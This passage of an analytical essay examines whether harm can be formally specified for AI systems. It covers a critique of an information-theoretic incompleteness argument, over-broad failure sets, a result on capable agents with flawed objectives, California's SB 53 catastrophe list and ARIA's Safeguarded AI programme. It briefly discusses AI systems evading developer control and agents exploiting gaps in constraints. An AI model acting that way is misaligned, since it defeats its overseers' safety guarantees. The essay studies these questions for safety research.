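The argument compares two quantities. Let O be whether an outcome is really harmful, and let S be the label that the specification gives it. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about O before we see the label. The mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the label removes:

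I(O; S) = H(O) − H(O | S)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains once we know the label. Young claims that H(O) is always greater than I(O; S), so some uncertainty always remains.

Suppose two of eight equally likely outcomes are harmful. H(O) is then about 0.81 bits. If the specification labels exactly those two outcomes as failures, the label removes all the uncertainty, so I(O; S) is also about 0.81 bits. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, but the two can be equal. Young's own *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) uses the same measures to compare an AI agent's goal with the goal a person intended. It treats near equality as the ideal and a large gap as a fault called goal drift.

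To prove that there is always a gap between the specification and harm, Young therefore needs the further premise that harm is external to the specification. This could mean merely that harm is a fact about the world, regardless of what anybody wrote down. A collision is external in this sense, but the condition "the gap is below zero" captures it exactly in the braking example, so the conclusion doesn't follow on this reading.

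The premise could also mean that no specification fully determines what is harmful. On this reading, the conclusion only repeats the premise, so the theorem assumes incompleteness instead of proving it.

Ambiguity does not supply the missing step either. If people disagree about an outcome, O has no single value until somebody decides whose judgement counts. After that, a specification could match that judgement for any finite list of outcomes. An unlimited range of actions raises the separate problem of undecidability. Undecidability also limits exact monitors, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites it as an obstacle to detecting harm while a system runs.

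Young may still be right that nobody will ever specify harm completely. But the evidence for this comes from cases such as PDF files and contested injuries, and the inequality adds nothing to it.

### Failure sets that forbid too much

An incomplete specification doesn't necessarily let any harm through. The table compares three failure sets for the same eight outcomes.

| Failure set | Harmful outcomes missed | Harmless outcomes forbidden | Mutual information |
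|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 | 0.81 bits |
| Too narrow | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 | 0.29 bits |
| Too broad | 0 of 2 | 4 of 6 | 0.12 bits |

The broad set prevents every harmful outcome even though it captures the least information about harm, while the narrow set misses half of those outcomes. Mutual information is a poor measure of safety because it falls both when a specification misses a harm and when it forbids something harmless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the available actions.

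Young's argument therefore doesn't apply to a deliberately over-broad failure set. The designer only has to identify some outcomes that are clearly harmless and can forbid all the rest, without finding the exact boundary of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call such rules "conservative" and describe them as sufficient for safety but not necessary. One of their examples is a requirement that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world.

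An over-broad set of failure states makes an assistant less useful. A calendar assistant that always answers "busy" keeps its owner's secret, but colleagues can never book a meeting. Over-broad sets also fail when doing nothing can be harmful, as with the request for CPR instructions, because forbidding every doubtful outcome may leave the assistant with no permitted action. They suit a DNA synthesiser better, because refusing an order usually causes only a delay.

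*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more careful argument about missing information. It considers an agent that pursues a fixed objective and is judged only by outcomes. The agent's performance is called catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The upper baseline is the best that designers could expect from a policy chosen without knowledge of the world or their preferences. Such a policy would be useless but benign. The lower baseline is the best they could expect from a highly capable agent pursuing a goal unrelated to their preferences.

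They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will perform catastrophically unless its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designers want. Unlike Young's claim, this result depends on explicit conditions that critics can dispute. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, since the danger comes from the agent's competence.

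The result concerns objectives, but it also matters for failure sets. If a capable agent pursues a flawed objective and a narrow failure set is its only constraint, it can still search for the highest-scoring outcome outside that set. Marklund and colleagues find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. An over-broad failure set may have a similar effect, since it leaves the agent fewer ways to act.

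### A short list of catastrophes

Designers could also specify only a few disasters that almost everybody wants to prevent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, contains a legal attempt at such a list.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced kind of model, a frontier model, will "materially contribute" to a disaster above a certain size. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

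- It provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to it.

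The numerical thresholds are easy to write as a failure set. The set includes any state with more than 50 deaths, and states with fewer deaths if enough people are also injured or enough property is lost. The other conditions are harder. "Materially contribute" requires a judgement about causes, and the exclusion for public information requires a comparison with what people could have found elsewhere. Deciding whether a model's conduct would be murder if a human had committed it requires working out how the law's requirement of intent applies to a machine.

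A filter also has to act long before the fifty-first death. If an AI model helps somebody make a pathogen, the last chance to stop the harm may come when it answers a question about laboratory technique. The unsafe set would have to include that moment, and identifying it requires modeling what the person will do with the answer.

The list leaves out most smaller harms by design. The robotaxi accident in San Francisco is far below the threshold. A chatbot could separately lead 10,000 users into delusions without any single incident injuring more than 50 people. Agents that keep prices high could cost buyers more than $1 billion, but higher prices don't damage property, and the harm would build up over many sales.

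These gaps matter less in a law that mainly requires developers to assess, disclose and report risks, because regulators and courts can interpret its terms. The short list makes it easier to agree on what to prevent, but designers would still have to define each catastrophe formally so that a verifier could check for it. For biological weapons, they could use an approved list of DNA sequences to limit what a synthesiser can make, though this would not restrict the advice an AI gives.

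### What Britain's Safeguarded AI programme did

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, tried to put the proposal into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original plan for a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials.

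The programme also had a political aim. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, its May 2026 thesis, the programme was meant to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers whose guarantees people could verify.

The programme changed course in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, attributes the change to the speed of AI progress. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had been holding a competition to choose a team to develop the machine-learning abilities that the gatekeeper needed, but Dalrymple now expected many of them to arrive in general models anyway. He thought he would probably select no team, and ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed.

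ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into open-source tools for writing mathematical models and specifications and for checking proofs about them. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives a second reason for the change: a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient.

Its first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann considers the need urgent because AI is getting better at cyberattacks, and she cites an earlier DARPA programme as evidence that verification can help. In that programme, verified software, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of which was a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and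 air traffic control. He also expected faster feedback in information technology than in other fields.

Neither of them says that the programme had tried and failed to specify safety for power grids or clinical trials. The new focus is consistent with Dodds's argument, because microkernels and cryptographic software are on his list of systems that suit formal specification. But it isn't evidence for his argument, because the stated reasons for the new focus were different, and the thesis still names energy, transport and medical devices as later targets.

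The new thesis still aims to specify harm in probabilistic terms, for example as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. That comparison again depends on the baseline, and doing nothing is a poor baseline for a system already steering a car or running a power grid.

Ammann expects specifications to need more human attention as AI takes over writing proofs. If a machine can find a proof and a small, trusted program can check it, people mainly have to examine the specification and its assumptions. The programme therefore also funds research into how people can express what they want, find cases that a specification handles badly, and agree on acceptable risks. Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check models of epidemics, the climate and the economy for consistency rather than correctness, because the causes are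 uncertain.
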